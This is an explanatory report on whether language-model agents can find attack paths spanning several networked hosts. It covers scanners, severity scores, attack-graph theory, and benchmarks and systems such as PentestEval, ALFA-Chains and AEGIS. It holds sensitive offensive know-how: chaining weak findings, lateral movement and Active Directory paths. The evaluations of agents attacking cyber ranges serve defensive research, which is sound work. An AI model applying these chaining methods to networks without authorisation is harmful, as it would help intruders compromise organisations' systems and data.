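# Can language models find attack paths that cross many machines?

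## What a multi-host attack path is and why scanners miss it

An attack path is a series of steps that takes an intruder from a point of entry to a goal inside a computer network, where each step depends on what the intruder gained in earlier ones. Many paths cross several hosts, which are individual machines such as servers, laptops or virtual machines. The weaknesses along a path can be small, such as a forgotten file, an old password or an over-generous permission, and may go unfixed for years because none of them alone lets anyone do much damage. Scanners, the usual programs for finding weaknesses, examine one host at a time. Large language models, AI models trained on large amounts of text, can read output from many hosts together, and researchers and government evaluators are measuring whether they find paths that scanners miss.

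### A network of three hosts

Suppose a small company has three servers. The first runs its public website. A contractor left a copy of an old configuration file on it, and anybody who guesses the file's address can read it. The file contains the name and password of an account that the website once used to fetch documents from the second server, a file server that staff also log in to from home. Nobody has changed the password since. The third server holds a database of customer records. A firewall blocks every connection to it except those from the file server, which copies the records each night, and the database accepts queries from the file server's address without asking for a password.

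The company runs a scanner every month. The scanner's report lists findings, each of which is one weakness on one host. The first three columns below come from this report, but the information in the last two isn't in any report.

| Host | Finding | Rating | What an intruder needs first | What the intruder gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Old configuration file readable from outside | Low | An internet connection | A name and password for the file server |
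| File server | Login service asks for a password only, with no second check | Medium | A valid name and password | Control of an account on the file server |
| Database | Accepts queries from one trusted address without a password | Medium | Control of an account on the file server | The customer records |

Each entry in the last column supplies what the next row requires, so the three steps lead from the open internet to the customer records. An administrator who saw one low and two medium ratings would reasonably work on something else. Security researchers call what a step requires its precondition and what it gains its postcondition. The old file is a weak signal, meaning a finding that a scanner rates low or does not report at all, and that matters only in combination with others. The intruder reads a file, logs in and queries the database, without exploiting a programming error.

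### How a signature scanner works

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how vulnerability scanners work. A scanner identifies a host's operating system and main applications and matches them against a stored list of known vulnerabilities. It can also send test patterns to the host and compare the responses with signatures of known flaws. It then reports any matches. A scanner installed on the host picks up more detail than one running elsewhere on the network, including local misconfigurations, but it still compares only a single host with a stored list.

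The guide calls what this procedure finds a "surface vulnerability", a weakness that exists independently of any other. It adds that real weaknesses rarely exist in isolation, and that several low-risk ones can present a higher risk together. The scanner may label each of them low-risk and leave the person reading the report "falsely confident in the security measures in place". The scanner cannot test the combinations because their number is potentially unlimited.

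The three-host company also shows why a longer list of signatures would not help. Each signature describes a property of one host, such as a configuration file left at a well-known address, which thousands of websites may have. The attack path also depends on a relation between two hosts, because the password in that file opens the file server. Nobody can write a signature for that relation, since it is true of only this company.

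A person reading the scanner's report could work out how the findings relate, if they read far enough down the list. NIST warned in 2008 that scanners often report vulnerabilities that do not exist, and that someone with expertise has to interpret the results. Little has changed for scanners that test web applications. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes substantial proportions of false alarms from both commercial and open-source products, and calls the manual sorting of alerts the most costly stage of managing vulnerabilities. Someone with a long and partly wrong list will start at the top, so they are least likely to reach the low-rated findings.

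### What a severity score covers

A severity score usually determines the order of that list. The common standard is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, although some scanners use their own scales. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, classes scores up to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical. It also states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The database publishes base scores, which cover a vulnerability's innate characteristics, but not the environmental part, which would adjust the score to a particular organisation.

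The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit that maintains the standard, works through a case similar to the old configuration file. A flaw in a web server discloses the administrator's password to anyone who sends the right request. The guide tells the analyst to count only the loss of confidentiality. An attacker might well use the password later, but the flaw's description doesn't show that they can reach a login prompt. In a companion case, a flaw discloses the same password to somebody who already has an ordinary account on the machine. The analyst then counts full control, since that person could log out and log in again as administrator. How much an attacker can do with the password therefore depends on the access they already have, and an analyst who scores one flaw on one host has no information about footholds elsewhere.

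These cases also limit what the fictional report can show. The first flaw still scores 8.8, which is in the high band. A scanner that opened the old file and recognised a working administrator password would not have rated the finding low. The low rating is plausible because the scanner matched the file's address without interpreting its contents, and because the account belongs to a different machine. Some real scanners would do better on this file. A company that acted on the finding would then break the path at its first step without seeing the rest.

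CVSS version 4.0 takes some account of other machines. An analyst can record harm to a "subsequent system", as when a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker read files on the physical computer underneath. FIRST also recommends merging scan results with an inventory of the organisation's machines, so that a flaw on an important server scores higher. Both help, but neither would have caught the path in the example. The web server holds nothing valuable, so the inventory gives no reason to raise its score. The database's score could even fall under one of the recommended adjustments, which lets an analyst lower the score of a vulnerable system on a secure network that can't be reached from the internet. In the guide, a database flaw drops from 5.1 to 4.9 on these grounds. The adjustment is sensible while the attacker is outside the network, but not once the attacker controls the file server.

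The guide also includes a procedure for combining vulnerabilities. Suppose one flaw lets a remote attacker run code on a machine with little effect, and a second gives a local user full control. The analyst can score the chain using the ease of exploiting the first flaw and the impact of the second. The guide describes chaining as guidance for analysts and "not a formal metric". The analyst has to know which vulnerabilities belong together before scoring them, so the procedure only applies to a path that somebody has already found. To find paths, researchers have built formal tools such as attack graphs, which map the states an attacker can reach and the steps between them.

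### Testers, ranges and agents

The established way to find attack paths is a penetration test, in which skilled people make an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, specifies that testers use the same tools and techniques an adversary might. According to NIST, most of these tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities, on one or more systems, that give more access than any single vulnerability would. Testers who get in look around from their new position and attack again. The work takes expertise and many hours and can damage the systems under test, and NIST suggests that once a year may be enough. Penetration tests are therefore expensive and rare, while the cheap scans that organisations run frequently do not combine findings. A language model that could combine findings cheaply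 would fill the gap between scans and penetration tests.

A foothold is the first host or account that an intruder controls. Lateral movement is going from there to other hosts or accounts in the same network. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, intruders often have to pass through several systems and accounts to reach their target, and using legitimate passwords with the network's own tools may be stealthier than bringing their own tools. In the three-host company, the foothold is the account on the file server and the lateral movement is a single hop to the database, so the intruder never controls the web server.

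A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks and defence. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a range multi-hop if the attacker must use footholds from earlier hosts to reach targets in other parts of the network. One example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that ends with the theft of data from an internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which the evaluators group into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

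A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that agents pursue goals with little to no human oversight. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) divides this software into a part that assembles the agent before the first prompt and a "harness" that then passes actions to the tools, shortens the accumulated text and tracks the state of the work. A test result therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and might change with a different scaffold.

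The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that a model can take into account at once. Everything a tool prints is added to that text, and a long attack produces a lot of output. Evaluators have allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single run on The Last Ones, with the scaffold compacting earlier material as the run went on. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) points out that compression may remove critical facts as well as preserve them. If a summary of the web server's files leaves out one old password, the agent has no password to try when it reaches the file server.

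### Noticing, connecting and carrying through

Finding an attack path across many machines takes three abilities, and a language model may be good at one and poor at another. The first is noticing the old configuration file among everything else the web server exposes. The second is connecting the facts, which means seeing that the password in that file is for the file server and that the database accepts connections only from that server. The third is carrying the attack through, which means logging in, finding the way to the database, recovering when a command fails, and retrieving the records.

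Models have more trouble noticing a weakness that has no entry in a public catalogue, such as a forgotten file with a password in it. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark that scores the stages of a penetration test separately, found that models easily collected weaknesses with a CVE number, the standard identifier for publicly known vulnerabilities, because the official records follow a fixed format. For weaknesses without a number, the models in most scenarios listed far more items than the reference answer contained, and only a small portion were correct. Newer models may well do better than these 2025 ones, but long lists of mostly wrong items are weak evidence that a model can notice the weaknesses that make up an attack path.

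Two weaknesses connect only if the postconditions of the first (what the attacker gains) satisfy the preconditions of the second (what the attacker needs), and most pairs do not fit. For example, Jiang and colleagues note that an attack that only lets the intruder read files cannot prepare one that requires running commands. Their system builds cyber ranges by chaining real vulnerabilities that an agent has already exploited individually. It rejected 92.3% of 23,789 proposed combinations before building anything, because a later step would have had an unmet requirement.

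An attack chain that works on paper can still fail in practice. A firewall may block the connection that an attack needs to make back to the attacker, or the captured host may lack a necessary tool. Jiang and colleagues built the 1,840 networks that had passed the paper check and gave an agent working procedures for attacking them. The agent reached the final goal in 62.4% of the networks. Some of the failures may reflect the agent's limits rather than a broken chain, since it had only an hour and 300 turns for each attempt. Agents that had to find the path themselves then attacked the networks that remained. Of the runs that broke into the entry host, between 24.5% and 47.0% did not complete the path. This is the clearest sign in these results that gaining a foothold is different from end-to-end success, which means reaching the final goal. But it does not isolate the ability to carry out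 a known path, because an agent that stalls after the first host may have overlooked the next weakness, or seen it and missed the connection.

Different kinds of evidence test the three abilities to different degrees. Theoretical work on attack graphs shows how hard it is to search for paths, but it doesn't involve language models. In desk tests, a model reads a description of a network and proposes a path. These tests measure connecting, but they measure noticing only to the extent that the description includes irrelevant detail, and they don't measure carrying through. Emulated networks and cyber ranges require all three abilities, but a success rate alone doesn't show which one was lacking, and an agent with a stated target can assume that someone has put a path there. The choice of weaknesses also matters. Jiang and colleagues built their ranges from publicly catalogued vulnerabilities,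 each exploitable by itself, and a scanner with current signatures could in principle list them all. Success on such a range is good evidence of connecting and carrying through, but weak evidence that a model notices weaknesses a scanner would rate low.

A live network is a more realistic test of noticing because nobody has planted the path. But nobody has a complete list of the paths either, so testers can count the paths an agent found but not the ones it missed. In reports of real intrusions, it is hard to establish how much of the noticing and connecting the model did and how much came from the people directing it.

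## The theory of attack graphs and the cost of searching them

*On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack graph as G = (S, A, S_o, S_g). S is the set of states, each of which describes what the attacker has gained so far. A ⊆ S × S is the set of actions, each an ordered pair of the states before and after a step. S_o contains the initial states and S_g the goal states. A successful attack path is a sequence of states (s_0, s_1, …, s_n) that passes through every state in S_g. Older definitions only require the sequence to end in one goal state. The stricter version suits the paper's tests, where an attacker may have to copy data from as many as 48 databases.

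### The three-host company as facts and rules

The fictional company with three servers gives a very small graph. Its intruder can gain three things: the password in the old configuration file, control of the file-server account, and the customer records. The intruder either has or lacks each of these, which makes 2³ = 8 conceivable states. Each gain depends on the one before, so only four states can occur: the intruder has nothing, the password, the password and the account, or all three. S_o contains the state with nothing, S_g contains the state with all three, and A contains the three actions that lead from each state to the next.

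A program has to work out these states from facts about the network and general rules about attacks. Three rules are enough here.

| Rule | Preconditions | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The attacker can connect to a host; the host shows a file to anyone; the file contains a password | The attacker has the password |
| Log in | The attacker has a password for an account on a host; the attacker can connect to that host; the host asks for nothing else | The attacker controls the account |
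| Use trust | The attacker controls an account on one host; the firewall lets that host connect to another; the other host answers it without a password | The attacker has the other host's data |

The rules don't mention specific hosts, so they would work for any company. The facts are specific to this company, such as that the old file contains the password to a file-server account, or that the firewall lets the file server connect to the database.

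The program applies whichever rules it can. An intruder on the internet can connect to the web server and open the file, so the program adds the fact that the intruder has the password. Only the password was missing for a login to the file server, so the program adds control of the account. All the preconditions for using trust now hold, so the program adds access to the customer records. Another pass adds no new facts, so the program stops.

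The program cannot take the first step unless its input includes the fact that the old file contains a file-server password, and the company's scanner did not report that fact.

### Enumerating every state

Oleg Sheyner and colleagues built their graphs from complete network states. Their 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, uses model checking, a technique for testing whether a system can enter a forbidden state. The user describes the network and states a property, for example that the intruder never gains administrator rights on the database host. If the property is false, an ordinary model checker returns one counterexample, which is an attack, while Sheyner's modified version returns all of them. It finds every state reachable from the start and keeps only those from which the forbidden state can be reached.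 Sheyner and colleagues prove that the resulting graph contains every attack the model allows and only states that are part of an attack.

Their test network had two servers behind a firewall and a monitor watching traffic to and from the internet, and the intruder could use four kinds of attack step. Describing the network's state took 91 bits, which allows 2⁹¹ states, but only 101 were reachable, and the tool finished in about five seconds. In one path, which resembles the three-host example, the intruder takes over the first server, makes the second server trust it, logs in to the second from the first, and uses a local flaw to become administrator.

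Adding two hosts and four kinds of step produced a model with 229 bits and 6,190 reachable states, and an attack graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. The run took two hours, but model checking took only five minutes of that. The paper attributes the rest to its own graph-building procedure, so better code would have shortened the run without making the graph smaller. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) reports that the tool produced 10 million edges in about 15 minutes on 10 hosts with five vulnerabilities each, and that its running time grew exponentially with the number of hosts.

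The growth comes from treating each combination of an intruder's gains as a separate state. If an intruder can take ten independent steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of steps already taken and 3,628,800 orders in which to take all ten. An analyst only needs to know that each of the ten steps is possible.

### What attackers gain, they keep

Also in 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik proposed a way to avoid the combinations in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*. They assumed that no step an attacker takes interferes with another, which they called monotonicity. Under this assumption, an attacker who gains a password or control of a host keeps it, and a precondition that becomes true stays true.

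Under this assumption, the order of independent steps doesn't matter, and the program only has to record, for each fact, whether the attacker can make it true. The model for which Sheyner's tool produced 5,948 nodes needs at most 229, one for each bit. The search builds one layer per pass. Layer 1 holds everything the attacker can gain in one step from the start, layer 2 holds everything that becomes possible after that, and so on. In the three-host company, the password is in layer 1, the account in layer 2 and the records in layer 3. The search ends when a pass adds no new facts, so with |A| facts (A here means facts, not actions) there can be at most |A| passes. Each pass compares at most |A| facts with |E| possible exploits. The total is therefore at most on the order of |A|² × |E| comparisons, which is polynomial, whereas the number of states was exponential.

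The assumption is not strictly true. Ammann and colleagues give the example of an attacker who relays traffic through an intermediate host and uses up the host's only free port, which blocks a second relay. They reply that a clever attacker can switch the port back and forth, so treating both relays as available does little harm. They also report that a laboratory at their university had spent over a year encoding exploits from penetration testers' training sessions and had found none for which the assumption was less plausible than in this example.

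Detection is a more serious exception, because a defender who notices the intruder can change the password or disconnect the host. Ammann and colleagues leave such cases out of their model, so the graph describes what an unopposed attacker could reach. An agent that triggers an alarm or locks an account with wrong guesses may lose a path that the graph still shows as open.

### Logical attack graphs

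*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) introduced a tool of the same name that works from facts and rules, as in the three-host example. A scanner on each host supplies the vulnerabilities and running services, a firewall tool supplies the permitted connections, and a public database supplies each vulnerability's effect. Administrators enter by hand who holds which accounts. The rules describe general methods of attack, so new vulnerabilities rarely require changes to them. A single rule covers lateral movement. If the attacker controls one host and the network lets that host connect to another, the attacker can connect to the other host too. On a real network with hundreds of users, the tool detected a breach of the security policy caused by software vulnerabilities, and the administrators fixed it.

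Each node in the 2006 version's graph is a single statement, such as "the attacker can change files on the file server", instead of a snapshot of the whole network. In the paper's example, the attacker can gain this ability in two ways, through a flaw in the file-sharing software or through careless sharing settings. Both require control of the web server, and the graph records that dependence once. A statement holds if at least one of its derivations has all its preconditions met.

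No rule in MulVAL has more than two hosts that can vary freely, so a network of N hosts needs on the order of N² derivation steps. Ou and colleagues generated graphs for simulated networks of 1,000 fully connected machines on one desktop computer with a gigabyte of memory. The machines all had the same vulnerabilities, so the experiment measured the speed of the search and not whether the paths would have worked. A year earlier, *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) had found no system that had analysed more than 20 hosts.

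With a compact graph, finding one path or learning that none exists is quick, but listing every path can still take exponential time. An earlier version of MulVAL had this problem on a real network of 20 machines. Sheyner's group also proved that finding the smallest set of attack steps that, if blocked, would prevent every attack is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

### The arithmetic of fifty hosts

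Suppose a scan of 50 hosts reports 20 findings on each, or 1,000 in all. A three-step path has 1,000 choices for the first finding, 999 for the second and 998 for the third, which makes 997,002,000 ordered triples. A program that checked a million a second would need about 17 minutes to try them all. A fourth step would raise the number to 994 billion and the time to eleven and a half days, and a fifth would raise the time to 31 years.

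A language model could not check even the triples one by one. At 100 tokens each, checking them would take almost 100 billion tokens, about a thousand times the 100 million that evaluators have allowed for a run on The Last Ones. A model that finds such a path must have left nearly all of the combinations unchecked.

Preconditions make this possible. Suppose, for illustration, that in 1 of every 100 ordered pairs of findings, the first provides what the second needs. A triple has two such links, so about 1 in 10,000 triples survives, leaving roughly 99,700. If an intruder on the internet can use only 20 of the 1,000 findings as a first step, about 2,000 triples remain. If the last step must also use one of the 20 findings on the database host, about 40 remain. A person could read through 40 candidates in an afternoon, but real links are not independent, so the true number could be much higher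 or lower.

A logical attack graph does not list the triples. If each of 1,000 findings yields one new fact, the layered search makes at most 1,000 passes over the findings, or a million checks, however long the path is. Recording every combination of gains could require as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with 302 digits.

So the search is not the hard part if someone has recorded what an attacker needs to exploit each finding and what they gain by doing so. Severity ratings don't include this information.

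### Paths through accounts and permissions

Some attack paths involve no vulnerable software. Most large companies record their accounts, computers and permissions in a directory, commonly Microsoft's Active Directory. Identity-based path mapping treats this directory as an attack graph. The nodes are accounts, groups and computers, and an edge means that whoever controls one node can take control of the next. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces the popularity of the idea to work by Dunagan and colleagues. Administrators can extract the permissions from the directory, and the tool BloodHound has made the analysis standard practice in company security.

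Login sessions also add edges, because an intruder who controls a computer can often take over the accounts of people logged in to it. Suppose a trainee's account belongs to a support group, the group can administer a certain laptop, and a domain administrator, who controls the whole directory, is logged in to that laptop. The trainee's account is then three steps from control of the network. A signature scanner would not report this path, because it contains no flaw for the scanner to detect, and each permission may be justified.

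The search is simpler than in MulVAL. Each edge requires control of only one node, so the program never has to combine several preconditions and can use an ordinary shortest-path search. But the map covers only what the directory and the session records contain. It could show where the file-server account leads once an intruder has it, but not that the password is in an old file on the web server.

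*Thinking in Graphs* (2026) applies the same kind of map to a language-model agent's findings. In its worked example, a medium-rated finding moves up the list because it is part of a seven-hop path to control of the entire directory. The graph also shows that tightening two sets of permissions further along would cut more paths than fixing any single entry point. Both results come from graph calculations that would give the same answer if a scanner or a person had supplied the findings.

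### What a language model could add

Graph tools have joined findings across hosts for more than twenty years, so this ability is not new with language models, but the tools can only join findings whose meaning someone has encoded. In 2005 MulVAL had no rule for vulnerabilities that only leak information, because the public database did not specify what an attacker would learn. Ou and colleagues thought this tolerable, since 84% of the database's entries were of the kinds they did model. The old configuration file is of a kind they did not. An administrator could add the missing rule in a few minutes, but the tool would still need to be given the fact that this file contains that password.

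Missing and wrong inputs can make attack graphs seriously inaccurate. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) gave MulVAL the network layout and the output of a commercial scanner for 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations. Two teams of security specialists then attacked the machines for two days. They compromised 29% of the hosts that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for hosts it had classed as possible. The low rate for "possible" hosts is weak evidence against the tool, because two days may have been too short. The 29% is much stronger evidence, although the environment favoured the attackers, with poorly patched software and simulated users who opened every attachment. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame the scanner's errors and MulVAL's interpretation of the vulnerability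 data, and see little reason to doubt the tool's logic.

A language model might supply what is missing by reading material that nobody has encoded, such as vulnerability descriptions, scripts, odd configuration files and accounts of past intrusions. In *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the bottleneck is the supply of rules, not the reasoning engine. Their system uses models to turn published intrusion reports into rules for a MulVAL-style program. It fully recovered 300 of the 334 attack steps in 20 reports and missed only two. The program could then derive the attacker's goal for 19 of the 20 reports. But it took its starting facts from the same reports, so this result shows that the rules fit together but doesn't show that they would find a path in a real network.

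The procedure a model follows strongly affects its accuracy. On four of the reports, Hou and colleagues compared a single request for the whole chain with their staged procedure, which lists the steps first, fits their conditions to a fixed vocabulary and then repairs broken links. They scored the preconditions and postconditions by F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that were found. The single request scored 47.4% with GPT-4.1 and 51.3% with the newer GPT-5.2, while the staged procedure scored 94.5%. Over all 20 reports, the staged procedure averaged 80.9%.

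*CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) uses language models to turn short public descriptions of catalogued vulnerabilities into input for a planning program, whose error messages go back to the model for correction. In the best results, 86.9% of the outputs had valid syntax and 78.6% gave the planner a path it could solve. Another model judged up to 93.1% to be correct in meaning, which is weaker evidence. Each path uses exactly one vulnerability, so the method produces parts for an attack graph and does not test whether a model can connect hosts.

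Rules written with the help of language models can produce many doubtful paths. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, had two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, help write MulVAL rules for web applications and ran the rules on scanner results from 54 hacking exercises. MulVAL derived a path to a compromise in every exercise. But in 24 of them, no path contained any of the flaws the exercise was built around, and on average 83.9% of the paths involved none of the intended flaws. Some of those paths might still have worked, since an exercise can have more solutions than its designer planned. Newer models may also write better rules. The logical reasoning was fast, taking a median of 2.7 seconds.

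A wrong rule does more damage than a wrong finding because the program applies the rule wherever it fits. In a network of 50 hosts, a false rule about how one host can attack another could create up to 2,450 false links, one for each ordered pair. Careless naming can also create false paths. One of Hou and colleagues' reports described several separate campaigns, and the model gave victims in different campaigns the same name. The program then joined steps from different attacks into paths that no attacker in the report had followed. Somebody has to test such paths on the machines themselves, where even well-formed ones can fail. Unlike a graph tool, an agent that can act on a network could do part of this testing.

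A fair test of what language models add would therefore compare them with both a scanner and a graph tool, giving all three the same information. An agent that beats a scanner may only have matched what MulVAL could do in 2005. Stevanovic and Wachter propose comparing agents given no guidance, raw scanner output or an attack graph, but they have not yet run the experiment. Models and attack graphs can also be used together. Singer and colleagues' system, Incalmo, keeps an attack graph for the model to consult.

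How useful a language model is compared with a graph tool also depends on who is using it. A company can give a graph tool scans of every host, the firewall rules and the list of accounts. Once it has, a model is useful only for finding paths that the tool's encoded rules miss. An intruder starts with almost none of this information and has to discover the network one host at a time, so a model could help considerably even if it found only the paths a graph tool would find.

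## Desk tests that ask models to propose attack paths from network data

Desk tests ask a model only to propose an attack step or path, so a wrong answer points to faulty reasoning rather than a dropped connection or a mistyped command. If language models can combine findings from different hosts, desk tests should show it most clearly. But most published desk tests either cover a single web application or have a conventional program combine the findings.

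### Choosing the next step

*PentestEval*, published in December 2025, contains 346 tasks in 12 scenarios, each based on vulnerable web software. It tested nine models. At each stage, the model received the experts' correct output from the previous stage, so an early mistake could not affect a later score.

| Stage | What the model does | Measure | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Plans searches for weaknesses that may affect the target | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 | 0.41 |
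| Filtering | Discards weaknesses whose preconditions the target does not meet | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Deciding on an attack | Scores the remaining weaknesses by how useful they are now | Rank correlation with the experts' scores | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Writing an exploit | Writes a script or command for a given weakness | Share that had the intended effect | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Revising an exploit | Repairs one that does not run | Share repaired | About 0.6 | 0.81 |

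Overlap is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1. A rank correlation of 1 means the model and the experts put the weaknesses in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

Two certified penetration testers built the scenarios from real incidents and confirmed that each attack worked. Three other experts then attacked every scenario, without talking to each other, until they succeeded. All five reviewed and retested the solutions, merged those that overlapped and settled disagreements by majority vote.

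Filtering requires the model to compare each weakness's preconditions with the facts about the target. About half of the errors came from misreading version numbers. For example, models put version 5.0.20 outside the range from 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written in mathematical symbols, but answered correctly when it was written in words. A few lines of code would compare version numbers reliably, so part of the shortfall is easy to fix.

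The low scores for deciding on an attack are more relevant to attack paths. In one scenario, the attacker has to log in as an administrator with a weak password before uploading a file that can run commands. GPT-4o rated each weakness by what it could achieve alone, as a severity score does, and overlooked the need to log in first. The paper concludes that models "fail to reason about prerequisite relationships between weaknesses".

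Rank correlation only indirectly measures whether a model can find a working attack path. If a model ranks four weaknesses as the experts do but swaps the top two, it still scores 0.8, even though its first move might be impossible. A model could also score lower for preferring a different path that works. This second problem probably had little effect on the scores, since the researchers report that no model proposed a strategy the experts had missed.

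Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the average from 0.25 to 0.31, and the stronger models gained much more. DeepSeek-R1 rose by 0.23 to 0.55, and Claude 3.7 by 0.20 to 0.48. The original scores therefore partly reflect the prompt, as well as the age of the models, which all date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-3.5. Telling the models the immediate goal of each step, such as "log in as administrator", raised the average to 0.50. But those goals came from the answer key and revealed the order of the steps, which is much of what the test should measure.

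The researchers also ran the stages in sequence with GPT-4o, which completed 31% of the attacks. Success rose to 50% when they supplied the correct list of weaknesses, 53% when they also supplied the filtered list, and 67% when they added the experts' decisions. The paper's counts of successful runs imply slightly higher figures for the last three. Supplying the list of weaknesses helped at least as much as supplying the experts' decisions about which to use next, although with 36 runs per condition, the two gains differ by only a couple of runs.

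Each scenario starts from a single web address, and the researchers acknowledge that their focus on external attacks may miss what happens in internal networks. The scores therefore measure how well older models ordered the steps of an attack on one application. Linking findings across hosts requires the same kind of reasoning, but with many more irrelevant findings to rule out.

### Models that label and programs that search

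A model can also supply the parts of a path while a separate program does the search. In *ALFA-Chains*, Tulla, Vignali and colleagues (2025) took 1,880 exploits from Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made attack programs. GPT-4o used descriptions of each exploit and its underlying vulnerability to help label the access an attacker needs on the target host and the access they gain, on a scale from none to full control. The user describes the network by hand, including each host's software and connections. A planning program then looks for chains in which each exploit provides the access the next one needs.

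The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own for 100 exploits. The F1 score was 0.93 for the access an attacker needs but only 0.75 for the access the attacker gains. The vulnerability's CVSS record often lists the access needed. The access gained may depend on which account the vulnerable program runs under. That account differs between companies and no public description can supply it, so even a better model would need data from the host itself.

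The main test used a web server and a database server, with a firewall that made the database reachable only through the web server. The researchers had planted one chain of three exploits. The planner found it and 12 others, one of which the researchers carried out by hand. That chain differs from the planted one only in its last exploit. All 12 follow the same route, because the network has two hosts and one way in, though the paper presents them as novel. An administrator would still want to know about them, because patching one flaw would leave the others usable.

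The planner also worked on larger networks. With 200 simulated hosts in six subnets, it found one chain in about three seconds and 13 in about 26 seconds. To test how much the labels mattered, Tulla and colleagues relabeled every exploit that gains administrator access as gaining only ordinary user access. Seven of the 13 chains remained, so wrong labels can hide a large share of the paths without necessarily hiding all of them.

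Every exploit in this system targets known software, so a signature scanner could in principle report each weakness in a chain. The method joins findings that a scanner lists separately, but GPT-4o did none of the joining. The method would also miss a password in an old configuration file.

Other projects combine models with structured data in different ways. In *Using Retriever Augmented Large Language Models for Attack Graph Generation* (2024), a model extracts the affected product, version and type of problem from vulnerability descriptions so that a program can retrieve related descriptions. *GARAGE* (2026) applies retrieval to cars, whose electronic control units form a small network. Its model does more of the linking between steps because it writes the attack path itself, but it may use only components and connections that appear in the retrieved evidence, which limits how much it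 can invent.

### A system with full knowledge of the network

The most realistic test of path generation took place on the network of CIDeX 2025, a large cyber defence exercise. Its IT section had 30 Windows client machines, 11 servers and five network appliances, divided into four compartments. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) wanted to generate attack paths for the exercise automatically. In *AEGIS*, they first tested whether two existing agents could do it. Cochise was designed for attacks on multiple hosts, and OpenHands is a general coding agent. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had to discover the network as they attacked it.

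Neither of the two agents, Cochise and OpenHands, reached lateral movement in any of its three runs. Both found hosts, services and possible vulnerabilities, but Cochise never gained a foothold. It dismissed exploits without trying them when a version number did not match, and it concentrated on minor information leaks on the web server instead of examining other hosts. OpenHands gained a foothold in every run but lost its connection eight times in total, and each time it repeated the same exploit instead of setting up a more stable connection. It also searched only one internal subnet for further targets.

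Tung and colleagues attribute these failures to poor judgement rather than lost context, since both agents kept track of what they had found. But this diagnosis depends on the researchers' view of what a skilled tester would have done. The trial also had only six runs, and infrastructure failures ended them after two to five and a half hours. Unlike in a desk test, OpenHands had to keep a connection open, and it might have proposed a good path without that requirement.

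AEGIS separates finding weaknesses from exploiting them. It starts with administrative access to every host. Scripts list the software on each host and test which other hosts that host can connect to. Language models then search for known vulnerabilities in the software and for published exploit code. They also suggest up to five misconfigurations per host, such as weak file permissions or exposed configuration files. At this stage a model could find something like the old file on the fictional company's web server.

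An agent next tries each exploit separately, from a machine in the same compartment as the target so that firewalls do not interfere. The agent has to leave a file in a specified place on the target. The system checks for the file directly, because Tung and colleagues don't trust models to judge their own success. For each exploit that works, a model records the sessions on other hosts that an attacker needs beforehand, the connections the exploit requires, the sessions it provides, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. These records form an attack graph.

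A search program then looks for a path from a machine outside the network to a goal that a person has chosen. Each move is a real attack that takes 10 to 20 minutes, so trying every sequence would take too long. The program instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries the most promising sequences more often while still sampling others, and it uses the confidence scores to choose which moves to try first. If an exploit fails, the program rules it out from that position and tries something else. A completed path has therefore worked on the actual machines, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible description.

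One path passed through several hosts and ended with control of the domain controller, the server that runs the company's directory. The model found weaknesses, described them formally and carried out the attacks, but joining the weaknesses into a path was mostly left to the search program. AEGIS therefore shows that models can supply useful material for an attack graph, but not that they can find the path themselves. It also does not show that full knowledge of the network explains why AEGIS succeeded where the two agents failed, because AEGIS used a different model, Kimi K2, and a different scaffold.

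In the exercise, two scenarios from AEGIS compromised three and four hosts, while two by human experts compromised 11 and 28. Much of this gap is because the experts first gained control of the directory and then used it to spread to many machines at once, which AEGIS cannot do. More important here, the scenarios used different weaknesses. AEGIS relied mainly on catalogued vulnerabilities with public exploit code, while one of the expert scenarios used no such vulnerabilities and relied entirely on abusing the normal design of Active Directory. A signature scanner would be least likely to reveal that kind of path, and AEGIS did not produce one.

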